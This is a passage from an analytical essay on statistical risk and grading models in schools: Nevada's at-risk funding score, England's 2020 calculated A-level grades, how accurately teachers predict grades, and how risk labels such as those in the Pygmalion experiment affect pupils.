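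According to the Nevada Independent, the switch to the score cut the number of pupils who qualified for at-risk money to about 63,000, roughly a quarter of the earlier number, while the amount per pupil rose from about $300 to almost $3,000. On those figures, total at-risk funding more than doubled.

The number of pupils who bring in at-risk money has since fallen further, from 60,793 for fiscal 2025 to 50,970 for fiscal 2026, although the score still flags a fifth of pupils every year. It fell because each pupil brings in only the largest amount she qualifies for. English learners bring in 0.45 of the base, and special education has its own fund, so flagging a child in either group adds no money. At least 59% of flagged pupils were in neither group in the earlier count, while only 53% of flagged pupils brought in at-risk money in the later one. The state's at-risk spending fell by about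 $32 million as a result, but that is weak evidence that fewer children needed help.

### When the unfair error is a missed child

Tanner and colleagues found that the score flagged 46% of Black pupils, 23% of Hispanic pupils, 9% of White pupils and 4% of Asian pupils. It flagged 24% of boys and 17% of girls, and more than half of the children in foster care. Because the flag brings money to schools, these gaps favour the schools of Black pupils and boys, though they would suggest a risk of harm to those pupils if the flag led to a lower track.

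The next table uses the real flag rates for Black and White pupils, but the graduation figures are invented.

| | 1,000 Black pupils | 1,000 White pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Will not graduate on time | 300 | 130 |
| Flagged | 460 | 90 |
| Flagged, and will not graduate | 240 | 52 |
| Flagged, but will graduate | 220 | 38 |
| False positive rate | 31% | 4% |
| Share of future non-graduates missed | 20% | 60% |

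Because a flag brings extra money to a pupil's school, the share of future non-graduates missed is a more relevant measure than the false positive rate. The score misses 78 White pupils who will not graduate, and the share missed is three times as high for White pupils as for Black pupils. The false positive rate is about seven times as high for Black pupils, but those 220 false positives benefit the pupils' schools. With other graduation figures, the gap in the share missed could be smaller or reversed, so the flag rates alone don't show which group loses.

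Calibration errors also have different effects when scores determine funding. If a forecast is too optimistic about a group, that group's schools receive less money than they should. If Nevada used Wisconsin's scores, which were too pessimistic about White pupils in particular, it would direct money to White pupils ahead of non-White pupils who needed it just as much.

Nor are false alarms free, because the law fixes the number of flags. If F is the number of flags and D the number of pupils who will not graduate, then

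missed pupils = false alarms + D − F

Suppose 190 of 1,000 pupils will not graduate and the state flags 200. If 90 flags are wrong, 110 are right and the state misses 80 pupils. With only 200 flags, each additional wrong one means another missed pupil. A school with an ordinary early warning system can miss fewer pupils by flagging more, but Nevada can't do this without changing the law.

Some schools may lose far more than others because of children the score misses. In testimony to the Commission, the advocacy group Educate Nevada Now (2024) described a school of about 2,000 pupils in a low-income neighbourhood where only 45 brought in at-risk money, although about 1,300 came from families with verified poverty. At statewide rates, about 250 would be expected to. At another school, where every pupil qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, only one pupil brought in at-risk money. The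 children at these schools may be likely to graduate despite being poor, in which case the score is working as intended. Checking this would require comparing pupils' scores with whether they graduated.

### The test that WestEd did not run

Tanner and colleagues argue that the score directs money more precisely than a poverty count does, but they assume that Infinite Campus's algorithm accurately identifies a pupil's risk. Their study contains no AUC, calibration check or graduation rates for flagged and unflagged pupils.

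The flagged pupils do resemble children whom most people would consider in need. The state verified poverty, by matching families to assistance programmes, for 74% of flagged pupils and 42% of all pupils. Tanner and colleagues say such overlaps give the score some face validity, meaning that it looks reasonable. This is weak evidence, because the score already uses economic data, and a model that relied too heavily on poverty would overlap with it even more.

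The test results are better evidence, since pupils took the tests about seven months after the October count. In English, 60% of flagged pupils scored at the lowest of four levels, compared with 26% of the others. But the previous year's test scores might have predicted this just as well. The score also flagged only 39% of all pupils at the lowest level in English. These pupils made up 34% of all pupils and the law allows flags for 20%, so giving every flag to a pupil at that level would have reached at most 59% of them.

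The score could be properly checked for older pupils, because those in eleventh grade in October 2022 were due to graduate in 2024, more than a year before the study came out. But the score also covers children who have just started kindergarten, and a five-year-old flagged in 2022 is not due to graduate until 2035. Forecasts for such young children probably depend more on family circumstances, because schools have few results for them.

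In the study's only causal test, Tanner and colleagues compared schools just above and just below the cut-off for one star, the state's lowest rating, which brings extra support. In Clark County, which includes Las Vegas and has more than two thirds of Nevada's pupils, the rating raised mathematics scores by 0.33 standard deviations for all pupils and 0.20 for flagged pupils. The result for flagged pupils was statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and the effect on their English scores was too small to distinguish from chance. The test doesn't show whether the at-risk money itself helps, because it measured the effect of the school rating and the support that comes with it.

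### Flags that move from year to year

Researchers don't need graduation records to check whether a score is stable. A pupil's chance of finishing school can change within a year, but if many pupils' scores change a great deal in that time, some of the change is probably noise.

In 2022/23, 63,047 pupils brought at-risk money. By the next year 27% of them had lost the status because their score was no longer in the lowest fifth, and another 17% had left Nevada's public schools. New pupils replaced most of them, so the total fell by less than 4%. If the state had used verified poverty instead, 12% would have lost the status because their family's situation had changed. (An appendix to the study swaps two labels, which would make this 14%.)

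Part of the difference comes from the size of the groups. Suppose GRAD scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.83 from one year to the next, which is fairly stable. About a third of the pupils in the lowest fifth would still leave it within a year, because many are just below the cutoff. The actual figure was 32% among pupils who stayed in Nevada's schools. If the state used the same scores to flag 42% of pupils, the share with verified poverty, only about 22% of those flagged would leave the group. Under the poverty measure, about 14 to 16% of those who stayed in Nevada's schools actually left the group. More than half of the gap between the two measures could therefore come from flagging fewer children rather than from a less reliable score.

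The movement is also hard to interpret because a pupil can leave the lowest fifth either when her own record improves or when other pupils' records get worse. Her record may have improved because help worked or because a bad term ended. Scores could change without any change in the children if the company revised its model between two Octobers. The state could learn more by following the pupils who lost their flags. If they graduated much more often than pupils who kept theirs, the changes in score were informative.

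Changes in the number of funded pupils are a budget problem for a district, whatever their cause. Washoe County, which includes Reno, went from 5,057 funded pupils to 3,224 in one year, a 36% fall that meant a loss of about $6 million at the fiscal 2025 rate. Changes in scores accounted for slightly more than half of the fall. Under the poverty measure, the county's count would have fallen by 7%. The percentages in Brown and Tonking's slides imply that Washoe's funded count then rose to about 4,600, while Clark County's fell from about 53,600 to 43,000. Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* puts Clark County's loss at $36 million.

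### Precision, secrecy and sex

The best argument for the score is that Nevada has little money to spare. Counting every child with verified poverty would have raised the number of funded pupils in 2023/24 from 61,000 to about 143,000, and the same $200 million would have provided about $1,400 each. A school can do more with $3,294 for a child who is both poor and failing than with $1,400 for every poor child, including those who are doing well.

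However, selecting just a fifth of pupils, which a lottery could also do, is an advantage only if the score identifies the right children. It probably does so better than poverty alone, because it also uses academic performance and attendance, and such data predicted results far better than family background did in most tests on stored records. But nobody can say how much better, or for which groups, until the state compares scores with who graduates.

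Outsiders can't easily make that judgement from the formula, because Infinite Campus keeps it secret. The Nevada Independent reported that principals did not know which factors the score used and that the weight of each was unknown. A principal therefore can't tell why a child lost her flag, and a district can't forecast next year's budget from its own records. Secrecy does make the score harder to manipulate. Low scores bring money, so a school that knew the weights might gain by recording more absences or suspensions, or at least have less reason to correct mistakes in its records.

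Sex became the most disputed feature. When WestEd presented its findings in November 2025, the higher rate for boys (24%, against 17% for girls) led Commission members to question the use of sex in the company's formula on legal and ethical grounds, according to the Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025). Suppose a boy and a girl have identical records and are both close to the cut-off. If the model gives boys lower scores, his school may get $3,294 and hers nothing. The argument for including sex is that if boys graduate less often than girls with the same records, a model that ignored sex would miss more boys who need help. The company or the state could test this by using graduation records to check the model's calibration for each sex. Removing sex would probably not close the gap in rates, because boys and girls also differ in marks and behaviour.

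### The state's review

In March 2024, before WestEd reported, the Commission voted to remove the fixed fifth from the law and let the State Board set the number of at-risk pupils every two years. The legislature ordered a wider review in 2025, and by September the Board was considering chronic absence and verified poverty as alternatives.

At the November meeting, members complained of a "roller coaster effect" on district budgets. They asked for ways to smooth the funding, several more years of data, and a simpler index that would imitate the GRAD score with fewer variables. Such an index would be easier to understand, but it would also reproduce the score's mistakes. Building the index from actual graduation records would be safer.

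In February 2026 Brown and Tonking, of the consultancy APA, showed the Commission that averaging two years' counts would soften sudden losses but give growing districts money for fewer pupils than the existing rule does. A month later, in *Recommendations for Weighted Student Count Approaches* (Brown and Tonking, 2026), they advised keeping the existing count and looking at the definition of "at-risk". They asked whether the count was volatile simply because the definition was so narrow, and whether pupils who lose the status still need support to keep up their progress. The second question points to a weakness in the formula, since a school that helps a child enough to raise her score may lose the money that paid for the help.

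In April the Commission backed a different method, counting pupils on a single day in the current year (Nevada Commission on School Funding, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026). This would match the money to the children in school, but it would not stop their scores from changing. In February the Commission had also supported letting pupils bring more than one kind of extra funding, excluding special education, if the state provided more money. That would restore at-risk money for many flagged English learners.

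In April, members working on the at-risk definition were still waiting for evidence on whether the money helps. WestEd planned to report in July on how at-risk status affects test scores, absence and graduation. The Nevada Department of Education's July *Support Materials* list impact findings and a paper on the stability of at-risk funding. An impact study can show whether flagged pupils benefit, but not, by itself, whether the score identified the right pupils.

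By late 2026 the public argument was mainly about falling enrolment. In November, Hernandez (2026) reported in *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?* that state and district officials were proposing changes to steady the budgets of shrinking districts. On 5 December, *Nevada Bill Would Lock School Funding to October Enrollment* (Focal News, 2026) described a bill backed by Clark County's school district that would replace quarterly enrolment updates with one yearly count.

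The Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026), a set of slides from May, lists the fixed fifth as one of four possible topics for the Commission's own bill. Removing the fixed fifth requires a change in the law, and the next regular legislative session is in 2027. The State Board could replace the GRAD score sooner, because the law already lets it choose the measure.

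## England's statistical grades and the claim of objectivity

In August 2020, England used a formula to set teenagers' exam grades after the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic. People often defend such calculations as more objective than a teacher's opinion, and Wisconsin's officials similarly defended their dropout forecasts as "math". England's grades were objective only in the sense that the same rule applied to everyone. "Objective" can also mean that no human choice affects the result, or that the result is not biased for or against anyone.

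### From a ranking to a grade

English pupils take A levels at about eighteen, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked schools to state which grade each pupil would probably have got in each subject, and to rank the pupils. The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A levels graded A*, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%, and the share graded B or better from 51% to 65%. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, almost all the teachers it interviewed had generally predicted how their pupils would do on a good day.

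Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' rankings but used a formula to decide how many pupils in each class would get each grade. For most classes it was

share getting a given grade or better = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's earlier pupils who got that grade or better in the subject. The adjustment allows for differences between this year's pupils and earlier ones in their results at GCSE, the exams pupils take at sixteen. Among pupils nationally with GCSE results like those of the earlier classes, p is the share who would get the grade or better, and q is the same share for pupils with results like this year's. Finally, r is the share of pupils whose GCSE results are on record, using the lower of the figures for this year and for earlier years.

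Take an invented class of 25 pupils who did somewhat better in their GCSEs than earlier classes, with r at 0.8.

| | A* | A or better | B or better | C or better | D or better | E or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pupils (c) | 4% | 20% | 48% | 84% | 96% | 100% |
| Adjustment, 0.8(q − p) | 0 | +4 | +8 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast for this class | 4% | 24% | 56% | 88% | 96% | 100% |
| Pupils, by the formula | 1 | 6 | 14 | 22 | 24 | 25 |
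| Pupils, by teachers' grades | 2 | 8 | 18 | 24 | 25 | 25 |

The exam boards then gave out the grades in rank order. Daniel, ranked fifteenth, has a B from his teachers, but the formula allows only 14 grades of B or better, so he gets a C. Ten of the 25 pupils get a lower grade than their teachers gave them. The pupil ranked last drops from a D to an E because one in 25 earlier pupils got an E.

Daniel's own GCSE results hardly affect his grade. They count only towards the class average, so if he swapped results with the pupil ranked last, everyone's grade would stay the same.

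Finally, the exam boards turned each pupil's position into a notional mark and set national grade boundaries so that each subject's results came close to a national forecast. This could move a pupil near a boundary up or down a grade.

The formula did not use pupils' ethnicity or family income. But a school's past results partly reflect who goes there, so they can act as a proxy for background. If nobody at a school had got an A* in a subject in earlier years, and the current pupils had GCSE results similar to those of earlier pupils, the formula forecast no A* grades in that subject, however good the best pupil was.

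### The exception for small classes

A handful of earlier pupils is a poor guide to how this year's will do, so Ofqual relied more on teachers' grades in small classes. It measured size with a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

H = 2 × this year's pupils × earlier pupils / (this year's pupils + earlier pupils)

Pupils got their teachers' grades if H was below 5 and the formula's grades if it was above 15. In between, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − H)/10. A class of 8 with 24 earlier pupils has an H of 12, so its teachers' grades count for 30%. A class of 3 with 9 earlier pupils has an H of 4.5 and keeps its teachers' grades.

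Teachers had graded generously, so subjects with small classes did well. In Latin, where 72% of schools were below the lower limit, the share of grades at A or better was 20 percentage points above the national forecast. In psychology, where 8% of schools were below the limit, it was half a point above. Ofqual had expected this kind of effect and considered lowering grades in larger classes to keep the national totals steady, but decided that this would be unfair to the pupils in them. Those pupils were still at a disadvantage, because they competed for the same university places as pupils from small classes.

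At independent schools, which charge fees, the share of grades at A or better rose by 4.7 points to 48.6%. At comprehensives, which don't select pupils by ability, it rose by 2.0 points to 21.8%. Small classes are a likely reason for the larger rise at independent schools, but Ofqual did not test this. Both rises were about a tenth of the 2019 level. The share rose much less, by 0.3 points, at sixth-form and further education colleges. They often teach large groups, so the formula probably decided more of their grades.

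### The choices behind the formula

People choose a model's target, its features, the years of data it uses, its cut-offs, and how to weigh different kinds of error. In England, the education secretary influenced the target by asking for a grade distribution similar to previous years'. Ofqual chose the features, which were the ranking, the school's record and GCSE results. Coursework and practice exams counted only through the teachers' judgements. For A levels, Ofqual used three years of past results. More years would have provided data on more pupils, but a school's older results may reveal little about its current teachers.

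The limits for small classes show how much such choices can matter. Before it had the real grades, Ofqual used 2019 data to simulate three pairs of limits, assuming that teachers would grade 30% of pupils one grade too high.

| Limits for H | Rise in grades at A or better | Extra grades among 733,015 A-level entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.43 points | about 3,200 |
| 5 and 15 (chosen) | 0.89 points | about 6,500 |
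| 10 and 20 | 1.51 points | about 11,100 |

Ofqual also had to weigh the harms of grading too low against those of grading too high, a value judgement that statistics could not settle. It recognised that grading too low would do pupils more harm. But generous grades for everyone would have been unfair to applicants from the years before and after, and would have made the grades less credible.

These choices were mostly reasonable, and Ofqual made them public. It released its long technical account on the day pupils got their A-level results, and *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (Ofqual, 2020) announced three more reports that December. Nevada's formula, by contrast, is secret. Openness lets outsiders argue with the choices, but the results still depended on those choices and on the teachers, whose rankings decided which pupils in a class got the good grades.

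### Whether the grades were biased

The process lowered 39.1% of 718,276 A-level grades from what teachers had proposed, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Ofqual described the remaining errors as "unbiased" and considered it "proven" that the formula did not favour any demographic or socio-economic group.

The evidence for this came from applying the formula to 2019, when the real results were known. Schools' intakes had very little effect on the forecasts' accuracy. But this comparison tested how many of each grade a school would get, which can be right even if the grades go to the wrong pupils. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the formula gave more than 90% of pupils a grade within one of their real grade. That test left out schools with fewer than ten pupils in the subject and assumed that teachers would rank their pupils correctly. All ten lowered grades in the invented class would meet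 the "within one grade" standard, which is lenient because a pupil can lose a university place over a single grade.

Once Ofqual had the 2020 rankings, it could check the whole process. It had no exam results to compare the grades with, so it checked whether gaps between groups had changed since 2018 and 2019. The next table shows the percentage of A-level grades at C or better, using figures from Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020), which divides pupils into thirds by how poor their neighbourhood is.

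| | Poorest third | Richest third | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 exams | 72.6 | 80.3 | 7.7 |
| 2020, teachers' grades | 85.0 | 89.3 | 4.3 |
| 2020, calculated grades | 74.6 | 81.0 | 6.4 |

Compared with past exam results, the calculated grades were not harsh on poor pupils as a group. The gap between the richest and poorest thirds was smaller than in 2019. Past exams are the better comparison because the aim was to forecast exam results. The process lowered results by 10.4 points for the poorest third and 8.3 for the richest, which looks like bias against poor pupils, but at A* it lowered them more for the richest third (5.9 points against 4.2).

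A fuller analysis, Lee, Stringer and Zanini's *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level*, found no evidence of systematic bias by ethnicity, disadvantage or other characteristics. The calculated grades preserved the existing gaps between groups more closely than the teachers' grades did.

In 2020, A-level boys lost their lead over girls with similar GCSE results and backgrounds, a change large enough for Ofqual to consider it important. The lead had been 0.16 of a grade in 2018 and 0.11 in 2019. Ofqual saw its disappearance as the continuation of a trend, although the lead fell more than twice as much as it had the year before. Lee and colleagues point out that GCSE grades showed no such change, which makes a general bias towards girls less likely. The lead also disappeared in the teachers' own grades, so the formula did not cause the change.

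In *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, Noden, Rutherford and colleagues studied the A-level candidates, about one in ten, whose calculated grades were in total at least three grades below what their teachers had proposed. After allowing for pupils' schools and subjects, they found no evidence that poverty made such a loss more likely, but it was one to two percentage points more likely for girls and Asian pupils. However, background data were missing for over 40% of candidates at independent schools and sixth-form colleges, and the study did not try to explain why some schools lost more than others.

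Comparing group averages also can't reveal the formula's most predictable error. The formula tended to grade pupils too low at schools that had improved in ways their GCSE results did not show, and too high at schools that had got worse. If both kinds of school have similar numbers of poor pupils, the errors cancel out in poor pupils' average, but individual pupils still get wrong grades because of how earlier pupils at their school did.

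### Four days in August

Pupils got their calculated A-level grades on Thursday 13 August. After complaints from many of them, Ofqual told the exam boards on Monday 17 August to give each pupil the higher of the calculated grade and the teachers' grade. According to Noden and colleagues, 68% of A-level candidates had at least one grade raised. GCSE pupils, whose results came out later, got the higher grade from the start. Ofqual's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* records that its chair, Roger Taylor, apologised publicly.

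The reversal removed the harm from grades that the formula had set too low, but it did not correct for differences in how generous teachers had been. A pupil with a cautious teacher could now lose a university place to an equally good pupil whose teacher was optimistic. Nobody can know which grade was closer to the one a particular pupil would have earned, because the exam never took place.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* reviewed all four nations of the United Kingdom and found that each had combined teachers' predictions and rankings with earlier results. The regulator's director general, Ed Humpherson, complained that debate about algorithms "veers between blind optimism in their potential and complete rejection", according to its *Securing public confidence in algorithms*.

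### When the expected result depends on background

An earlier English measure, contextual value-added, did use pupils' backgrounds, but to judge schools. It appeared in school league tables in the late 2000s and compared pupils' results with those of pupils across the country who had the same earlier results, sex, ethnicity, age and level of poverty, among other things.

Suppose that pupils with a certain test score at eleven go on to average 40 points at sixteen, but the poor pupils among them average 36. At one school, all the pupils are poor, all had that score at eleven, and they average 38 at sixteen. The school is 2 points below expectation if its pupils are compared with all pupils who had that score, but 2 points above if they are compared only with the poor ones.

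The government dropped the measure, arguing in the Department for Education's *The Importance of Teaching* (2010) that expecting less of children because of their background entrenched low aspirations. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Unveiling school effectiveness* (2023) explains that the current measure, Progress 8, adjusts only for results at the end of primary school.

The usual reply is that unadjusted tables penalise schools for taking poor children. *The importance of adjusting for pupil background in school value added models* (Leckie and Goldstein, 2019) examines this argument for Progress 8. A University of Bristol policy briefing (2019) reports that adjusting for background would noticeably change the national ranking of more than a fifth of schools, and recommends publishing an adjusted score next to the existing one.

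The government's objection is strongest when teachers or pupils receive the lower figure as a target, and experiments on teachers' expectations test whether that does harm. It is weaker when the figure is only used to compare schools, since the school in the example may be teaching very well. But adjustment can also excuse bad teaching. If poor children tend to go to worse schools, those schools cause part of the difference between 40 and 36, and the adjusted score hides this. Publishing both scores seems best, because the unadjusted score shows the gap and the adjusted one gives a fairer idea of what a school with many poor pupils has achieved.

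### How well teachers forecast

A school that rejects a statistical forecast will usually rely on a teacher's instead. In research that Ofqual reviewed, about half of teachers' grade predictions were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. In GCSE English in 2011, teachers of 332,300 pupils expected 77% of them to get at least a C, but only 65% did, a difference of about 40,000 pupils. Schools had a reason to be hopeful, because the number of C grades counted in their official performance figures.

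Teachers rank pupils well, but the grades they predict are badly calibrated, which is why Ofqual kept their rankings and replaced their grades. In recent studies, teachers' predictions had correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 with actual grades. These correlations may overstate how well a teacher can rank one class, because exam boards' data usually combine pupils from many schools. It is easier to tell a strong pupil from a weak one across a whole country than to order 25 classmates, several of whom are almost equally good.

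Teachers' errors also differ between groups. In the studies Ofqual reviewed, the gap between teachers' assessments and exam results was sometimes related to pupils' sex, ethnicity, special educational needs, home language or age within the school year, but the effects were mostly small and varied by subject. Teachers tend to overestimate disadvantaged pupils more than other pupils, except among high achievers, where they overestimate disadvantaged pupils less.

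That exception matters for university admissions because applicants in England normally apply with predicted grades. *Minority report* (Murphy and Wyness, 2020) found that teachers were more likely to underpredict the grades of disadvantaged high achievers than those of other high achievers. Applicants with underpredicted grades were also more likely to end up on courses for which they were overqualified.

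Burgess and Greaves (2013), in *Test Scores, Subjective Assessment, and Stereotyping of Ethnic Minorities*, compared teachers' assessments of English primary pupils with externally marked tests. Teachers rated some ethnic groups lower, and others higher, than white pupils with the same test results. Part of this difference may arise because a test and a year's classwork measure different things. But the pattern was consistent with teachers judging a pupil partly by how earlier pupils of the same ethnic group had done at their school. If so, these teachers were doing roughly what the 2020 formula did when it based pupils' grades on the results of earlier pupils.

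TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020*, a summary of Ofqual's research, reports that teachers' grades averaged about half a grade above earlier years' results. Most relationships between grades and factors such as subject and school had not changed substantially. Teachers seem to have been generous to most kinds of pupil, which would have raised grades nationally without greatly changing which pupils did better than others.

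### Teacher and model on the same pupils

Few studies compare teachers' forecasts with a model's for the same children. *Trust4Ed* (Pereira, 2024), a master's thesis, did so with data from 45 Portuguese primary schools. The model used third-grade information, including test marks and psychological tests, to forecast who would fail Portuguese or mathematics in fourth grade. Teachers had also recorded whether they expected each pupil to succeed. Of the 310 pupils in the test set, 158 failed.

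| | Teachers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Failing pupils identified | 154 of 158 (97%) | 151 of 158 (96%) |
| Passing pupils wrongly flagged | 127 of 152 (84%) | 23 of 152 (15%) |
| Flags that were right | 55% | 87% |

On these figures the model is far better than the teachers, since it finds almost as many failing pupils with less than a fifth of the false alarms. But the teachers are unlikely to have expected 281 of 310 pupils to fail. The answers may have been recorded the wrong way round, but then the teachers' predictions would have been misleading, because 25 of the 29 pupils they expected to fail passed. More probably, the teachers took "success" to mean more than passing two tests, in which case the table mainly compares two different cut-offs.

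A fairer test would be to have teachers rank their pupils, and then compare the 158 they ranked lowest with the 158 the model gave the highest predicted risk. Pereira also looked for which teachers would gain most from using the model, but no recorded characteristic of the teachers made a clear difference. With at most 11 test pupils per teacher, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

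The timing of the forecast may matter more than whether a teacher or an algorithm makes it. Pereira describes a study by Eegdeman and colleagues (2022) in which some teachers predicted dropout better than some algorithms at the start of the school year. At that point a teacher can talk to a pupil and watch how she works, while the algorithm has no marks to use. Once the first marks were available, the algorithms did at least as well as the teachers.

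## What a risk label does to a pupil

A school that shows teachers a forecast at the start of the year may change the outcome it is trying to predict. Teachers and counsellors may treat a pupil differently once they see her labelled "high risk", and she may think differently about herself. A change in a pupil's results caused by the label is called a labelling effect. It can be good or bad for her, and a school can learn almost nothing about it from the model's accuracy.

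### From the label to the result

Suppose Ruth, the invented eighth-grader, starts high school with a red label. Her new teachers may expect less of her. If her mathematics teacher gives her easier problems and less time to answer, she will learn less mathematics. If she finds out about the label, she may stop trying because she expects to fail, as pupils in Wisconsin warned, or she may work harder to prove the school wrong. She may also get the help that the label is meant to bring, such as tutoring or a call to her parents.

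These effects can occur together and work against each other. Tutoring may improve Ruth's algebra while the weekly walk to the tutoring room makes her believe she is a weak student. A study that compares only graduation rates measures the three effects combined.

Low expectations can also lower a pupil's marks without affecting what she learns. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy when a teacher's mistaken belief changes how the teacher treats a pupil, and the pupil's achievement changes to match. A teacher who only gives the same work a lower mark is showing bias in judgement. Either could stop Ruth graduating, because she needs passing marks. But to find out whether a label has reduced learning, a school needs a test marked by someone who has not seen the label.

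### How harm can make a model look better

Suppose a school labels 100 of its 1,000 pupils as at risk. If the label had no effect, 30 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900 would fail. The table compares this case with one where the label does harm and one where it brings effective help.

| | Label does harm | No effect | Help works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged pupils who fail | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Flags that were right | 40% | 30% | 20% |
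| Failing pupils the school had flagged | 47% | 40% | 31% |
| AUC of the flag | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The model scores best on all these measures when the label harms pupils and worst when the help works, and a vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.70.

Calibration changes in both cases. The model forecast a 30% risk for the flagged pupils, but 40% of them failed in one case and 20% in the other. An auditor who sees only the records can't tell whether the model misjudged these pupils or the label changed their results.

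The mismatch also disappears when the school refits the model to the new records. If the label does harm, the new model correctly forecasts a 40% failure rate for such pupils. If the help works, it forecasts 20%. The school may then stop flagging these pupils and withdraw the help, and their failure rate will return to 30%. This is a further problem with what Perdomo and colleagues call a self-negating prophecy.

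A label's good and bad effects can also cancel out. Suppose a model forecasts that 30 of 100 flagged pupils will fail. The label leads to useful help for half of the 100, whose failure rate falls to 20%, and only discourages the other half, whose rate rises to 40%. Overall, 30 pupils still fail, as forecast. To detect these effects, researchers have to compare labelled pupils with similar pupils who have no label.

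### The Pygmalion experiment

The best-known experiment of this kind used a favourable label. Rosenthal and Jacobson (1968), in *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, told teachers at an elementary school in South San Francisco that a new Harvard test could identify children who were about to make unusual progress. It was really an ordinary intelligence test. According to Snow (1969), in *Unfinished Pygmalion*, the children took it in May 1964. Rosenthal and Jacobson then picked a fifth of the pupils at random, and that autumn each of the 18 teachers received a list of the chosen pupils in their class, who numbered from one to nine. The children took the test again the following January and May, and again a year later.

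The table shows the average gain in IQ points between May 1964 and May 1965.

| Grade | Number of named children | Gain, named children | Gain, other children | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 12.0 | 15.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 10.7 | −0.7 |
| All | 65 | 12.2 | 8.4 | 3.8 |

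The overall difference of 3.8 points was statistically significant, but nearly nine tenths of it came from 19 children in the first two grades. The researchers thought younger children might be easier to influence.

The results for boys and girls were less consistent. On the reasoning part of the test, the named girls gained 17.9 points more than other girls, while the named boys gained 3.9 points less than other boys. When Rosenthal and a colleague repeated the experiment in two middle-class schools in the Midwest, the named boys gained more in reasoning than other boys, and the named girls gained less than other girls. The repeat experiment showed no effect on total IQ. Rosenthal and Jacobson had no explanation for the reversal.

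Critics objected mainly to the scores themselves. Snow examined the original data and found that the first-graders' average reasoning IQ at the start was 58, although the test had no norms below 60. One child's reasoning IQ went from 17 to 148, then to 110 and 112. Such scores probably mean that many of the youngest children did not understand the test or did not try. Teachers also gave the test to their own classes, so they could have encouraged the named children more.

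Thorndike, who later proposed one of the rival rules for fair selection, was harsher: "When the clock strikes 14, it is time to throw away the clock!" (quoted in a 1971 newspaper column republished by the Albert Shanker Institute).

Jussim lists five labelled children with extraordinary gains, such as from 18 to 122 and from 113 to 211, and reports that the difference between labelled and other children disappears without them. The published averages make this plausible. If all five are reasoning scores, as the two lowest are, removing them reduces the labelled children's advantage in reasoning from 7.1 points to about 1.4. But other children had strange scores too, so removing them only from the labelled group would bias the comparison against that group. The test therefore seems too poor to show whether the label worked.

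Snow also points out that the teachers could not remember the names on the lists and said they had hardly glanced at them. If a label had a large effect through teachers' expectations, the teachers would probably remember it.

### How long the teacher has known the child

Other researchers soon repeated the experiment, with mixed results. Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, combined 18 experiments in which researchers gave teachers false favorable information about pupils and later measured the pupils' IQ. The average effect was only 0.11 standard deviations, or less than two IQ points, but it depended heavily on how long the teachers had already taught the children.

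| Weeks of contact before the false information | Experiments | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 |
| More than 2 | 8 | −0.04 |

An effect of 0.32 is about five IQ points, enough to put the average child with a good label ahead of about 63% of the children without one. After more than two weeks of contact, there was no sign of an effect, probably because teachers trusted their own judgement by then. In one experiment that began late in the school year, 61% of the teachers said afterwards that they had not expected the named children to improve.

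Raudenbush also tested some of the criticisms of the original study. When teachers had known the children for two weeks or less, the effect was 0.21 even if the tester did not know which children had the label, so coaching by testers is unlikely to explain all of it.

In experiments where teachers had little previous contact with the pupils, the effect was 0.31 in grades 1 and 2, 0.04 in grades 3 to 6, and 0.25 in grade 7. If young children were simply easier to influence, the effect should not have risen again in grade 7. Raudenbush suggests that reputation explains the pattern. By third grade, teachers have heard about a child from colleagues, but in grade 7 many pupils move to a new school where nobody knows them.

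The comparison by weeks of contact is not itself an experiment. Researchers who reached teachers early also tended to make the false information more convincing, which may explain some of the difference between 0.32 and −0.04. In one study the principal met each teacher to stress the scores' importance, and in another the researcher falsified past marks as well.

Still, the pattern matters for early warning systems, because schools often use the forecasts when teachers know least about their pupils. According to Perdomo and colleagues, Wisconsin's counsellors mainly used the scores to sort new pupils entering ninth grade. A label that counsellors share with teachers in October would probably influence them less than one they see in August, but the delay may also mean that help comes later.

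### Expectations in ordinary classrooms

Teachers usually base their expectations on pupils' work, not on a false list from a researcher. Researchers record these expectations early in the year and test whether they predict later results after allowing for past marks, background and motivation. According to Jussim, most such studies find that when a teacher's expectation of a pupil is one standard deviation lower than the pupil's record would suggest, the pupil's results at the end of the year are 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations lower.

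To illustrate this, suppose that 30% of a group of pupils would fail, and that the group's results follow a bell curve as wide as the one for all pupils. If a label lowered their teachers' expectations by a full standard deviation, between 34% and 37% would fail. The harmful label in the table above raised failure to 40%, which would require a stronger effect than this.

Even 0.1 to 0.2 may be an overestimate, because teachers may know things that are missing from the researchers' data, such as that a pupil's parents are separating or that the pupil has stopped doing homework. A teacher's low expectation would then predict a bad result without causing it.

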